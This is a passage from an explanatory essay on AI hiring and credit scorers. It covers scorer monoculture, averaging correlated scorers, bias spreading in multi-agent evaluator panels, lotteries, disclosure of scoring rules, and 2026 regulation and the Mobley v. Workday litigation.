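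The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls such a competition a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, and on whether failing it is an absolute bar or only a mild disadvantage. A hiring score that a whole industry uses as a fixed cut-off is severe in both respects. Failing at one bottleneck can also hurt a person's chances at another. Jain and colleagues note that some employers have used credit scores to choose staff, so someone who missed a payment could be refused a job as well as a loan.

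With several assessors, people could build on their own strengths, as business schools could when several publications ranked them, but only if the assessors reward different things. A mixture of language models shuts out fewer applicants than a single model, but if all the models rate the same résumés highly, applicants have no reason to develop different strengths. They would have a real choice if one employer judged samples of work and another relied on references.

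Separate assessors also favour people who can afford to prepare for several of them, as with the SAT and the ACT. Employers have a reason to converge on whichever scorer is most accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* cites a theoretical limit on the damage from converging. If firms can freely choose between shared and independent rankings, their hires' total value to them is at least half what it would be under the best possible arrangement, and usually far more. The limit doesn't count what applicants give up to get hired.

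An employer can also make a bottleneck less severe without changing vendors by having someone read a sample of low-scoring applications instead of discarding them all. This takes staff time, but it shows the employer what kind of applicant the scorer misses.

### Combining scorers

Averaging several scorers should discourage gaming aimed at any one of them. It should also make scores more accurate, because some of the scorers' mistakes cancel out. If each scorer's typical error is σ and any two scorers' errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of the average of *n* scorers is

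σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If ten scorers have unrelated errors (ρ = 0), averaging their scores reduces the typical error by 68%. But when Kim and colleagues compared résumé ratings by models from different companies, the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, averaging ten models reduces the error by only 17%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by 19%. The real reduction may be larger, since errors in the human ratings may have inflated that correlation. Scorers that see different evidence, such as a CV and a personality test, should have less similar errors, though at a higher cost.

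A vendor might instead let several AI evaluators discuss each applicant. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested panels of four evaluators that rated how well a résumé fitted a job from 1 to 5. Each evaluator had its own focus, such as experience or impact. Over five rounds, they saw one another's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The 8,000 test résumés consisted of 200 originals in 40 versions each, which differed in the gender and ethnicity they suggested.

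In hiring and two other tasks, the variance of the AI evaluators' scores usually fell by about half or more. By the last round, the panel's average score moved less than about a fifth as much as it had at first. Members of a good panel also persuade one another, so agreement is not a fault in itself. More worryingly, when the researchers instructed one evaluator to follow ethnic and gender stereotypes for two rounds, its bias spread to the others and remained after the researchers removed the instruction. Neither building the panel from different models nor rerunning it with different random choices prevented this.

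An applicant facing such a panel might need a favorable score from only one evaluator, which would make coaching aimed at a single scorer worthwhile again. Employers could probably avoid the problem by collecting all the scores before any evaluator sees another's, then averaging them. Ganesh and colleagues did not test that design, which would be cheap because running one more model costs little.

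### Drawing lots among qualified applicants

The philosopher Kathleen Creel has proposed that firms add randomness to résumé screening. As Hedden and Raghavan describe the argument, people whom a shared screener would reject everywhere could reasonably object to its use if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people.

Suppose an employer can interview 10 people and 30 applicants meet its standard. If it interviews the top 10, the person in 11th place needs to rise only one place to get an interview, so it may be worth spending hours on a slightly better cover letter. If the employer instead draws 10 of the 30 names at random, each applicant has a one-in-three chance, and moving from 11th to 10th makes no difference. The pressure to rise a place shifts to applicants just below the standard, but moving from 31st to 30th gains them a one-in-three chance of an interview rather than a certain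 one.

Separate draws also protect people from a shared scorer's mistakes. If five employers share the ranking and each interviews the top 10, the person in 11th place gets no interviews. If each employer draws its own 10 names from the 30, each person in the group has only a 13% chance of missing all five interviews. The draws create no extra jobs, so other people will go without instead.

A draw also weakens the reward for real improvement. Someone who studies for a year and rises from 25th to 5th has the same chance as before. Employers could give higher scorers more tickets, which would restore some of the reward for both studying and polish.

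Hedden and Raghavan's main objection is that applicants differ in merit. The philosopher John Broome holds that a lottery is fair when people have equal claims to something they cannot share, and that people with unequal claims should get unequal chances. Hedden and Raghavan doubt the second idea and add that ordinary selection may be fairer than a lottery even if Broome is right. For example, if two applicants' fair chances are 90% and 10%, choosing the stronger one comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

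The objection is convincing when a score clearly separates two people, but much less so when one has 0.49 and the other 0.51. Employers could therefore limit the draw to applicants near the cut-off, where it would lower the quality of hires only slightly and where polish is most likely to decide the result. The dispute is philosophical so far, but a trial with real applicants could test whether they spend less time on polish when they know about the draw.

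A less arbitrary option is to favour applicants about whom the scorer is uncertain. Suppose one applicant's estimated value is 70 and could plausibly be as high as 75, while another, with an unusual career, is estimated at 65 but could be as high as 80. A method called upper confidence bound ranks applicants by the top of their plausible range, so it places the second applicant higher. People with unusual careers would then have less reason to disguise their histories.

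Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li and colleagues that tested this method on interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. The method selected a more demographically diverse group than methods that always choose the candidates with the highest estimates. Vendors may find it hard to sell, though, because an employer has to accept a candidate with a lower estimate now, while much of the knowledge gained benefits later users.

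### What to tell applicants

Employers and vendors often keep scoring rules secret to prevent gaming. In the Nairobi phone experiment, secrecy protected the ordinary score, but participants wasted effort on wrong guesses about the rules.

If an employer tells applicants only that an AI will judge them, they may adapt to what they guess will score well without learning which skills to work on.

A better approach is to publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret, as examiners do. An employer could announce that it will test knowledge of databases without revealing the questions or which answers earn the most points.

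This arrangement is harder to copy when a language model scores written applications, because applicants can use a published rubric, such as Purdue's, to practise on a similar model. Keeping the rubric secret gives less protection than it would with a human reader, because applicants can use a model to guess the criteria from the job advertisement. Even the employer may not know which wording its model scores highly, in which case it cannot fully disclose its scoring rule.

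Explaining a rejection can also help, depending on the explanation's content. An applicant who is told "You lack the required licence" knows what to do next, but one who is told "Your application was a poor match for the job description" may respond by copying the advertisement's wording.

### Evidence that is costly to fake

Employers risk less by disclosing more when they ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a supervised test, a sample of work or a record they can verify. Applicants then gain less from rewording their applications and more from being able to do the job. Supervised exams kept out the program that wrote nonsense essays, and a borrower's payment record is also hard to fake.

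Supervision prevents outside help during a test, but not coaching beforehand. Jain and colleagues point out that in the warrior society, coaching may raise children's scores more than their skill in battle. The best protection is a test so close to the job that preparing for it is useful training. For example, an employer hiring a customer service agent could have applicants handle a realistic complaint under supervision, since a language model could write the reply if they did it at home.

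The main drawback is the time applicants would spend. A two-hour test for the 2,404 applicants to an average pymetrics position would take 4,808 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, nearly all of it done by people who would not get the job. Strong applicants might also refuse, as many did when Avery and colleagues asked them to record an interview.

Testing only 20 finalists would take 40 hours, but the written application would still determine who became a finalist. Applicants who falsely claimed a skill could take finalist places from honest ones, even if the test later exposed them.

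Employers could share the cost of a test by accepting the same result. Frequent free retakes would reduce the risk that one bad day counts against an applicant with every employer, as it could at pymetrics. Verified records avoid that problem, but newcomers would still need another way to show their ability.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act classes many AI systems used in employment, education and credit assessment as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, among other duties. The National Law Review reports that these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell there, so an American hiring vendor with European customers will have to comply.

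One of the postponed duties concerns self-fulfilling predictions. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the systems later learn from. The duty does not address applicants who learn to write for a model.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, already in force, employers that use certain automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Knowing what the tool assesses is more useful to candidates than knowing only that it will be used, although ten days gives them time to rewrite a résumé but not to gain a qualification. Fines can reach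 $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but a state audit in December 2025 found fault with the law's enforcement.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a narrower one before the original took effect. The 2024 act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new act, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, drops this duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The law firm Davis Polk says the new act focuses on transparency, especially about decisions that go against someone. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then.

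Draft rules published in August set out what people must be told after an adverse decision and what counts as "meaningful human review", according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Applicants given a specific explanation could work out what to learn instead of guessing. A strict standard for human review could also make a single score less decisive, if it ruled out readings as brief as Purdue's.

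Mills reports that a Connecticut law, in effect since October 1, 2026, prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether discrimination law also applies to software vendors. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruiting tools and was rejected every time. HR Dive reports that some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had made them. He sued in February 2023, and in May 2025 the court allowed other applicants to join an age discrimination claim.

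On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that claims under California's discrimination law could proceed, even for people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the reasoning was that the alleged wrongdoing took place in California wherever the applicants lived, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there.

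About a week earlier, Lin had called Workday's opposing position "odd". According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, that position would apparently subject the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world". If Lin's reasoning stands, rejected applicants in many places may be able to rely on the law of the vendor's home state. The ruling lets the claims go forward but does not decide whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

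Lin also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. If scoring software does this, people have a reason to avoid medical leave or hide it. Discrimination law could therefore prevent this harmful adaptation, although that is not its purpose.

Workday says the claims are false and that its customers make the hiring decisions. On November 10, 2026, it asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. By then, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its argument, which is essentially that employers using the same vendor do not all assess applicants the same way. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how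 to configure them.

Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. The similarity illustrates how little applicants can learn from a rejection. It is weak evidence that the software made no difference, because most job applications fail anyway and the comparison leaves out the successful ones. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

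The plaintiffs will have to make their case without some of the most useful evidence. In May 2026 another judge allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Confidentiality can therefore prevent people scored by a vendor's software from seeing the vendor's tests of it, even when they sue.

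### Adaptation and concentration

Most of these rules aim to prevent discrimination or increase transparency. None requires an employer to check whether applicants are getting better at the job or only at applying, and none limits how many employers may rely on one vendor. A bias audit would not necessarily reveal that the same person had failed every employer's assessment, because it compares groups rather than one person's results across employers.

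Erin Kistler's lawsuit against Eightfold relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 American law that lets people see and dispute the information that credit bureaus and similar companies hold about them. If the courts apply the law to hiring scores, applicants could correct errors in their data instead of rewriting their résumés to make up for a problem they cannot see.

According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman propose making it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. Such a ban could push some employers towards less accurate tools, and it would achieve little if the remaining vendors' models gave similar results.

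A cheaper option would be for regulators to require large vendors to publish how often they reject the same person at every employer, and how often this would happen if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues made that comparison with pymetrics's existing records. Vendors could also report how scores change when people reapply, and employers could check whether those who raised their scores did better work once hired.
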